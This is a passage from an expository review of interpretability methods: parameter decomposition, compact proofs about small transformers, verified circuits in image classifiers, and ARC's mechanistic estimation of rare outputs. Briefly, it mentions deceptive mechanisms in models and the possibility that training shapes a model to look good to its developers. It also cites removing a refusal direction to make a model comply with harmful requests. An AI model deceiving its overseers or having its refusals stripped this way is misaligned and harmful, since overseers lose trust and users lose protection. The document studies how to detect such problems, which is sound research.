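*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the method. Each component was as large as the whole network, and the method kept the components with the highest attributions on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that this version needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Their replacement used smaller components and learned which ones matter on each input (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). The 2026 version adds an adversary and another simplicity penalty.

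The method writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each part uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which multiplies u by the incoming activation's component along v. For example, if v = (0, 1) and u = (2, 0), the activation (3, 4) has 4 units along v, so the part outputs 4 × (2, 0) = (8, 0). There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is whatever the parts leave out, so the parts and Δ always add up exactly to the original matrix. The method always treats Δ as unimportant, and a penalty keeps it small.

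A second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. An importance of 1 means that the part has to stay, and 0 means that removing any fraction of it should make no difference. To test these values, the method multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 whatever r is. If g is 0, then m equals r, so the part can be fully present, fully absent or anything in between.

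There are too many combinations of r to try them all, so training samples them in two ways. One draws each r at random. The other uses an adversary, which repeatedly adjusts the r values to make the output differ as much as possible from the original model's. If A and B both wrongly have an importance of 0, random draws change the output by about 1.7 on average, while an adversary can find the change of 5. Training then adjusts the parts and their importances to reduce the output change under both kinds of sampling.

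Two penalties keep the explanations simple. The first increases with the number of important parts on each input. A single rank-one part can do two unrelated jobs on different inputs, and the first penalty does not discourage this. The second penalty therefore rises faster than linearly with the number of positions where a part matters. For a part with importance 1 at n positions in a batch, it is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 666 for one part that matters at 100 positions, and about 567 in total for two parts that matter at 50 positions each.

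The dimensions in the paper imply that the importance network has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. It takes the whole passage as input, including tokens after the position it is assessing. The rule for which parts apply to a new input is therefore another network that nobody has explained.

### Loss with some parts removed

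Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, and split the other 28 million parameters into 38,912 parts. By the end of training, only 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. At each position, an average of 205 parts, or about 2% of the live ones, had an importance above zero.

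| What remains of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss. By this measure, the decomposition does about as well as the autoencoder that Gao and colleagues inserted into GPT-4, which scored 10%, and it covers every layer instead of one. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes the two models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

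Removing every part with zero importance, the simplest combination, raises the loss by 0.23. So the parts the method labels unimportant still contribute something together, even without an adversary.

### How much the adversary can change

The decomposition holds up against a brief adversarial search but not a long one. These are the KL divergences between its output probabilities and the original model's:

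| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the decomposition gave that token a probability of about 44%, and a divergence of 40.2 would mean a probability of less than one in 10¹⁷. Even the last row is not a worst-case guarantee, because a longer search could find a larger divergence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that the decomposition only partially meets the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination.

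Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring it to be met completely would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 inactive parts each add a little noise to the output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so that the noise cancels. Reducing the parts by random amounts typically changes the output by only about 0.09, but an adversary can change it by 5 by removing all the negative parts and keeping all the positive ones. That is as much damage as in the example with A and B, yet few people would want an explanation of the output to list all 1,000 parts.

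To limit this, the evaluation applies the same adversarial removals to all 128 passages in a batch. Removals tuned to the noise in one passage should do little harm in the other 127. Noise is therefore a less convincing explanation for a divergence of 40 than if the adversary could treat each passage separately.

They give a practical answer to how much robustness is enough. Someone who removes the parts that matter for biology, for example, wants the model to behave as before on other subjects, and is unlikely to choose a combination of parts that an adversary needed hundreds of steps to find. This is reasonable for editing a model, but it replaces a requirement that covers every removal with a judgement about which removals are likely. They therefore give up the argument that explanations must combine correctly.

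That argument needs only a narrower requirement. Combining explanations only involves removals that keep all the parts that matter on some group of inputs, and these are a tiny fraction of all possible removals. The lookup table fails even with a group of two inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest directing the adversary towards the parts that matter on other inputs in the batch, which would test the narrower requirement more directly. They say it remains unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for its explanations to combine.

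### Six parts or 150

The explanation of a single prompt depends heavily on the choice of test. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that predicts "her", once by removing everything else and once with random and adversarial removals.

| | Simple removal | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
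| Parts in the explanation | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with only those parts | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her" under adversarial removal | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts are easy to understand. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Together, the six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". They are enough to produce the answer, but they are not all that the model uses to produce it. They predict "her" much more confidently than the model does, presumably because they leave out parts that support other words.

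On another prompt, "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 as the next token. Removing the attention output parts in layer 1 at that position from the real model reduced this to 0.015. With only the parts in the explanation present, the same removal left the probability near 1. Under adversarial removal, it fell to 0.021, so only the adversarial test matched the experiment on the real model.

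Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably affects most research that looks for circuits by removing components, because few of those methods use an adversary. In a post about the paper, they say their results cast "some doubt" on the faithfulness of most such circuits. This inference is plausible, but it rests on a few prompts on one small model and needs testing on the published circuits. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads in the indirect object circuit, and they found large failures.

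A drawback of the longer explanation is that nobody has fully understood it. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the two main pathways among its 150 parts and don't attempt the rest. For the matching prompt about a prince who lost "his" crown, they found 160 parts, 95 of which also appear at the same position in the princess explanation. The two explanations together would contain 215 parts, and running both prompts with only those parts would be a small, direct test of whether explanations add up.

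### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, parameter decomposition raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, under all three ways they counted the parts. But the comparison favoured parameter decomposition because that method trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to imitate activations inside the model.

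They therefore trained transcoders on the final output too. A transcoder can read the original model's activations, or activations that already contain errors from the transcoders before it. They tested each method under both conditions, with these increases in loss:

| Method | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
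| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | About 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| Parameter decomposition | About 0.32 to 0.42 | About 0.32 to 0.42 |

Parameter decomposition loses its advantage when the transcoders are tested under the conditions they were trained for. Under the other condition, the transcoders fail badly, while parameter decomposition performs about the same. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating each MLP. A transcoder that imitated its MLP would work under both conditions, so the results are good evidence that training on the output made the transcoders less mechanistically faithful. They are weaker evidence that the parameter decomposition is faithful, because its training already included many kinds of partial removal.

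Another advantage over transcoders is that the method also decomposes attention. In layer 1, one query part and one key part work together across several heads to make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention. A circuit built from whole heads would split this one mechanism among several components.

### Different runs find different parts

If the method created a separate part for each context, a larger set of parts would fill up with narrow, specialised ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with four set sizes, the largest eight times the smallest, and the number of parts active at least once per million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of active features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The stricter removal test seems to prevent the method from becoming a lookup table of context-specific parts.

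However, the parts themselves are less stable than their number. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each part with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.28. Untrained parts scored 0.01, so the runs have something in common. Comparing only the directions that parts read from or write to gave about 0.5, while transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 (per-layer) and 0.61 (cross-layer).

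Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Méloux and colleagues found something similar with circuits in tiny networks. This possibility limits how explanations can be combined, because two explanations only add up if they use parts from the same decomposition run.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Even a perfect set of parts would only identify the weights that matter on an input. To show how the parts influence each other, Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs, in which the edge from one part to another is

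slope × activation of the source × importance of the source.

They then argue that explaining such a graph doesn't explain the computation. Nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone, because an edge records how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, not the function that connects them.

In the tent network, the slope at x = 0.5 is +1, so the edge from x to the output is 0.5. At x = 1.5 the slope is −1, so the edge is −1.5. Both edges are correct, but you can't tell from either one, or from their sum or average, that the slope changes from +1 to −1 at x = 1.

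An edge's attribution can also badly misestimate the effect of removing its source. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 10 higher than the second's. The first token then gets 99.995% of the attention, and the slope of that share with respect to the score difference is about 0.000045. Multiplying the slope by 10 gives an attribution of 0.00045, yet removing the difference would cut the first token's share by half.

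The argument applies less strongly to the transcoder graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, where the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input on a given prompt. The feature can be recalculated from those edges, as long as the attention patterns and error terms stay fixed. But these graphs don't give the rule for other prompts either, so the objection still applies to building a global explanation by collecting local graphs.

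Parameter decomposition therefore addresses only one condition for combining explanations, that the parts needed on different inputs don't interfere with each other. A global explanation also needs the functions that connect the parts. In a preliminary analysis of the MLPs, many of the strongest interactions were between parts in the same cluster, or involved a few parts that interact with almost everything. This pattern would make the functions easier to describe, but Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure crude and say it doesn't show how much the interactions affect the output.

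### Editing one part by hand

If the parts are real units of the computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept the direction it reads and changed the direction it writes to promote the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

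Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard way to train a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA with ten training examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They also say they picked this task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons. The edit is good evidence that the label describes what this part does, but not that a typical part would be as easy to edit.

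*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon case study, used the same model and parts. It restricted training to chosen parts and got better results after switching to the single part whose label mentioned only German. This is another encouraging but exploratory example.

### Common mechanisms and larger models

One reader of the post objected that the method depends on each part mattering for only a small share of tokens. The mechanisms that matter most for safety, such as those behind deceptive behaviour, might be active on many tokens after a model's final training. The method can represent common mechanisms to some extent, since the query and key parts for recent tokens were important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. But both penalties discourage such parts, and a part that appears in nearly every explanation does little to distinguish one input from another. The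 objection remains serious for mechanisms that are both common and complicated.

In the same post, Bushnaq and colleagues describe the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. The largest demonstrations so far still use models of around 100 million parameters, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this is ten to a thousand times smaller than the Gemma 2 models for which researchers have published sparse dictionaries. A rival method rewrites a weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* reports that applying it to a single matrix in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model changed the loss by less than 0.001. But one matrix is a small share of such a model, and a small change in loss doesn't establish that the matrix's parts can be removed in any combination.

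*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces computation in another way, by looking only for the parts of the model that process a chosen set of inputs. This takes much less computation than decomposing the whole model, but the explanation covers only those inputs.

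## Proofs about small models and circuits

A proof covers every case in a stated set, including cases that nobody has tried, whereas the adversary in parameter decomposition can miss failures.

A proof can establish an average-case claim, such as "the model answers at least 95% of these inputs correctly", as rigorously as a worst-case claim, such as "the error never exceeds 0.1".

### Average and maximum mismatch

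Researchers face the same choice when they define how well a simple explanation matches a network. In approximate causal abstraction, the explanation is a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The researcher pairs each variable with part of the network, such as a group of neurons. An intervention sets a variable to some value and the matching part of the network to the activations that represent that value. The overall mismatch is either the expectation E[d(i)] or the maximum, max d(i), over a stated set of interventions, where d(i) is the difference between the outputs of the causal model and the network after intervention i.

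Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c, and the explanation is that it computes S = a + b and then adds c, but its later layers actually treat any S above 15 as 15. The output is then too low by 1, 2 or 3 when S is 16, 17 or 18, so the maximum mismatch is 3. If the interventions set S to each value from 0 to 18 equally often, the average mismatch is 6/19, or about 0.32. If they set S to each value as often as two random digits would produce it, the average is 0.10, because sums above 15 are rare.

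There are only 190 combinations of S and c, so checking them all would prove any of these figures. Larger networks have too many combinations to check individually, so a proof has to cover many of them at once.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten such proofs with an explanation of how the model works. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Four positions with 64 possible tokens each give 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The models got 99.92% of them right on average.

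The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and it copies whatever it attends to into the output. For the input 20, 21, 20, 20, the 21 gets about 53% of the attention, so the model should output 21 even though the other three numbers are only one lower.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program, given the weights of any model with this architecture, never returns a number above the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on one model. The second part is far longer, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

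The simplest proof runs the model on every input, which requires no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input 3, 40, 12, 25, it checks inputs that keep the 40 and the final 25 but use only one of the other two numbers, such as 3, 40, 3, 25 and 12, 40, 12, 25. If the model answers 40 on all of these, it must also answer 40 when 3 and 12 appear together, because a mixture of the two can't push the model further from the right answer than the worse one does alone. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers.

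The shortest proofs consider two numbers at a time. They rely on the finding that the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the input. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst combination. If the model might fail on that combination, the proof counts every input in the group as wrong. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation because it replaces whatever the explanation omits with the worst possible values, instead of with zero or a mean.

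These are the averages over the 151 models, with operations and dimensions rounded to powers of two:

| What the proof considers | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

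The last column counts the values someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour, if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. Understanding the model better leaves fewer values to measure and generally allows a shorter proof. The simplified scores in the last row should save work on larger models, but they don't on models this small.

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But its bound allows about 787,000 wrong answers, while the average model gives about 13,000.

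### What a loose bound says about an explanation

Testing a model on 10,000 random inputs usually gives its accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points, so the proofs are more useful for testing the explanation than for measuring accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for grading any explanation of a mechanism, because a simpler explanation should allow a shorter proof and a more accurate explanation should allow a tighter bound. It also cites two follow-up papers, from 2024 and 2025, that use the method.

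Some evidence supports this. One of the simplifications assumes that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely. But even for the kind of proof with the clearest trend, how closely the models fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bounds.

The bound also depends on the proof method. Suppose the correct answer's lead over the other answers is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number y, which is either 0 or 1. When y = 0, the first term is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. When y = 1, the first is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. The lead is therefore always at least 9. But a proof that takes the worst value of each term separately gives a bound of only −1, because it adds the 0 from y = 1 to the −1 from y = 0, and these can't occur together.

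Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of the second term for each y into the first term before they look for the worst values. In the example, this gives a bound of 9. On the transformers, it raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations. The models and their mechanism did not change, so a low bound can reflect a weak proof rather than a bad explanation.

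### Small errors that might not cancel

Sometimes no such improvement is available. The matrix that determines attention between numbers has one component about 600 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that component causes little error. But this matrix is the product of several others, and multiplying them out takes a lot of computation. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately, they had to assume the errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting upper bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

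Suppose an error with 100 coordinates passes through a matrix whose entries are also small random errors. Each output coordinate is a sum of 100 terms. If their signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 10 times the size of one term. But if we know only the size of each entry, we can prove only that the sum is at most 100 times the size of one term. The gap between the typical error and the proved limit therefore grows tenfold with each multiplication, reaching 10,000-fold after four.

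To close the gap, a proof must explain why the errors cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-interpretable explanation. This is a serious obstacle to proofs about large language models, where errors pass through many more layers. The transformers in the study also lacked MLPs and the rescaling of the residual stream, and the part of the proof about copying still required multiplying out the full matrices. Running every input is infeasible for a large language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. The method also requires a formal score for each answer, which is easy to define for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "helpful advice".

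### Circuits that hold over a whole region

Gross and colleagues prove that a model gives right answers. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verifiers to prove that a circuit agrees with its model, whether the model is right or wrong. These verifiers can also certify explanations in terms of input features.

Their first guarantee concerns a region of inputs Z, made up of small neighbourhoods around chosen examples. They fix the activations of everything outside the circuit C, for instance at zero, and require that

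‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where f is the full network, f_C is the circuit and δ is the tolerance. This is a worst-case guarantee, but only within the region.

A circuit that keeps only the first unit of the tent network from the first section matches the network exactly at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so a test on those four inputs would find no error. At 1.1 the circuit outputs 1.1 and the network outputs 0.9, a difference of 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, a verifier checking the whole region from 0.7 to 1.1 would reject the circuit.

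A verifier normally checks properties of one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a larger network with a shared input. They then check whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. As with the certified bounds for autoencoders, the verifier usually computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs instead of exact values.

The second guarantee addresses the choice of ablation, which greatly changed the indirect object circuit's scores. It keeps the input fixed and requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance for any activations of the removed parts that some input in the region could produce. To check it, Hadad and colleagues give the network and the circuit separate inputs and copy the removed parts' activations from the network's run into the circuit's.

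At x = 0.5, the tent's first unit gives the right output if the second is set to zero. But an input of 1.2 gives the second unit a value of 0.2, and substituting that value lowers the output by 0.4. The circuit therefore fails the second guarantee if the region includes 1.2 and the tolerance is 0.1. Someone has to choose the region, so the result still depends on a decision about which replacements are reasonable.

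Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits in small image classifiers, using individual neurons as components for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other images. They started with the whole network and removed one component at a time, as long as the circuit still passed a test. One version tested sampled inputs, and the other used the verifier. These are the results for the first guarantee:

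| Images | Sampling-based circuits that met the guarantee | Components, by sampling | Components, with proof | Time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

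All the circuits found with the verifier met the guarantee by construction, because the algorithm never removes a component if the proof would fail. Most circuits found by sampling failed on some input very close to those used to find them, and preventing this required only one to three extra components. Sampling took less than half a second on average. For the second guarantee, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed, and finding circuits with a proof took between 3 and 90 minutes.

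### Four meanings of "minimal"

The third guarantee is that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. This can mean several things, which Hadad and colleagues illustrate with a six-component network with two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and a constant 0. The network combines all six with XOR. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂.

| Circuit | Kind of minimality |
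|---|---|
| The first five components | At least one component is essential |
| x₂, x₁, x₁ | Removing any single component breaks it |
| x₁, x₁ XOR x₂ | Removing any set of components breaks it |
| x₂ | No smaller circuit works |

The second circuit looks minimal when components are removed one at a time, but removing both copies of x₁ together leaves a circuit that works. This is the same problem as the two cancelling parts in parameter decomposition.

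Removing components one at a time is enough to reach the third kind of minimality if adding a component to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network violates this condition because x₂ works alone but x₂ with one copy of x₁ doesn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if a circuit must meet both of their guarantees, the region for ablations includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of allowed activations is also allowed. The last requirement is demanding because activations from different inputs may form a combination that no single input produces.

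To find the smallest faithful circuit, they search for sets of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. For example, if every faithful circuit needs C and at least one of A and B, then it must have at least two components. In some runs, the circuit found by removing components one at a time matched the lower bound calculated this way, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

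Verification takes too much computation for these methods to be used on large language models. Each attempted removal requires a new proof about the network and its circuit together, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Language adds another difficulty because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, and most points in a continuous region around its representation don't correspond to any text.

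### Estimating an average from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing proofs from the worst case to the typical case, which would treat unexplained errors as noise instead of assuming they are as harmful as possible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that helped fund their project, is pursuing this idea by trying to estimate a model's average behaviour from its weights, without proving the estimate or running the model on random inputs.

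The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a report is 10^−18. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10^18 inputs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million in total.

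The estimate depends on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to rule this out. ARC instead assumes independence until someone points out structure in the network that contradicts it, then updates the estimate.

ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, a term it hasn't formally defined. The main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose someone estimates from a simple argument that a model's average output is 0, then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs, because without an explanation for the hundred 1s, the estimate for every untested input stays at 0. If the model always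 outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation to get the right average.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of the network, a mechanistic estimator can always be at least as accurate as sampling with about the same amount of computation. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and doesn't have to be readable by humans, whereas most interpretability researchers look for partial explanations that people can understand. ARC requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

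In 2025, ARC reported mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It had also made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which the second layer is trained.

### Random networks without samples

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents ARC's most developed result, an algorithm that estimates a particular MLP's average output from its weights. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

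The average output of a single ReLU is easy to calculate. If its input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to Gaussian and nearly the same calculation works at every layer. To correct the remaining error, the algorithm tracks cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure departures from one.

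Tracking cumulants up to order K makes the mean squared error shrink in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width of the network. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error eightfold. This scaling depends on special treatment of terms that involve the same neuron more than once. When Wu and colleagues left it out, the error stopped shrinking with width.

For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, the paper's best algorithm provably takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, although the experiments mostly use ReLUs. The proof bounds the squared error averaged over random choices of weights, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any individual network.

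At width 256, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on arithmetic operations; in running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling because ARC hasn't optimised the code.

The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%, whereas 5,695 random samples would have only about a 1% chance of including such an event. An earlier ARC project on rare outputs, the subject of the talk *Low probability estimation*, also found that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling.

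### The gap between random and trained networks

Training makes the problem much harder. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since it does not yet cover trained networks. In a trained network, particular high-order departures from a Gaussian can matter a lot, and the current algorithm cannot identify which ones to track. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates are only reliable for random weights.

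The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to watch a network during training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and pass this record to the estimator. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher giving his own view writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". The algorithm also needs a known input distribution, and nobody has a formula for what people ask a chatbot. The researcher would accept learning this distribution from samples, because training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way.

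The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that existing methods break down as networks get deeper, even when the networks are random. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched the challenge to find better methods. Contestants may use sampling if it works better.

ARC has also released a collection of very small trained models for others to try to explain (Alignment Research Center, *AlgZoo*). They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The goal is to estimate a model's loss without sampling, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, calls this surprisingly difficult. The largest of these models that ARC's researchers believe they more or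 less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

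## When a partial explanation is scientifically useful

A complete explanation of a production language model is unlikely soon, since even a network with 432 parameters remains unexplained. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to claim. One well-tested example can be enough to show that a mechanism exists, but examples alone cannot prove that a behaviour never occurs.

### What different claims require

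| Claim | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism exists | One case, tested by intervention | Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before it writes the line |
| This is why one output occurred | Local faithfulness | Parameter names misled Gemma about one script |
| This intervention will have this effect | Mechanistic faithfulness across the range of use | Removing one direction stops a model refusing requests |
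| This behaviour never occurs | A worst-case guarantee and full coverage of inputs | A circuit never strays far from its image classifier within a stated region |

For the first claim, Lindsey and colleagues needed only one poem. It would stand even if Haiku never planned ahead in any other.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of explaining a single output from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which adds min to a random whole number below max. randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed it returns 2 to 9. Renaming the parameters to a and b reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1. This is good evidence that the names misled Gemma on this script, even if they don't mislead it on other code. It doesn't show which steps inside the model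 produced the error.

A claim about an intervention has to hold wherever someone plans to use it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing the direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, which researchers can test. A developer who relies on the claim needs it to hold for the models, languages and kinds of request they care about, but doesn't need it to explain anything else the models do.

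It is much harder to show that a behaviour never occurs. Hadad and colleagues' proofs did so for small image classifiers, within stated regions. Testing can't replace such proofs, because if a behaviour doesn't occur in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million conversations. Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

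A single case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. A partial explanation can therefore help people find a fault, even though it could never show that the fault is absent.

### How a false model can explain something

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, yet it predicts the pressure of ordinary air well. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that idealisations have lasting value because people have limited minds, and a model that ignores most influences can make one causal pattern easier to grasp. Which influences to ignore depends on what the researcher wants to understand.

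Will Fleisher applies this argument to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics complain that surrogates like LIME's only rationalise a model's output, because they work completely differently from the model. Fleisher replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent what they describe, and people still learn from them. So a surrogate's differences from the model don't by themselves disqualify it as an explanation.

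In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that a causal generalisation can explain something if it would stay true under interventions within some range, a property he calls invariance. For example, if a spring stretches 1 cm for each newton of force, raising the force from 5 to 10 newtons increases the stretch from 5 to 10 cm. With enough force the spring deforms permanently and the rule fails, but the rule still explains how the spring behaves below that limit.

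By this standard, a local explanation can be better than an average-case one with a smaller error. In the tent network, the slope of +1 correctly predicts the effect of any change that keeps x between 0 and 1. The constant 1/2 has a smaller average error over the full range, but it predicts that changing x has no effect.

Researchers have to intervene to find the range over which an explanation is invariant. The cross-layer transcoder for the small XOR network matched the network on every possible input but incorrectly predicted the effect of removing the second-layer neuron.

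### Knowing what an explanation leaves out

Someone who uses a surrogate of a neural network may not know which influences it ignores, and often can't look up the limits within which it holds, as an engineer can look up the force at which a spring deforms. Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that a partly false explanation can be useful, but argues that researchers have to evaluate the distortions each method introduces. She concludes that leading methods for ranking a model's input features fail as idealisations.

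Some methods partly meet this demand. For example, anchors come with a stated coverage, and attribution graphs have error nodes that show how much influence is missing.

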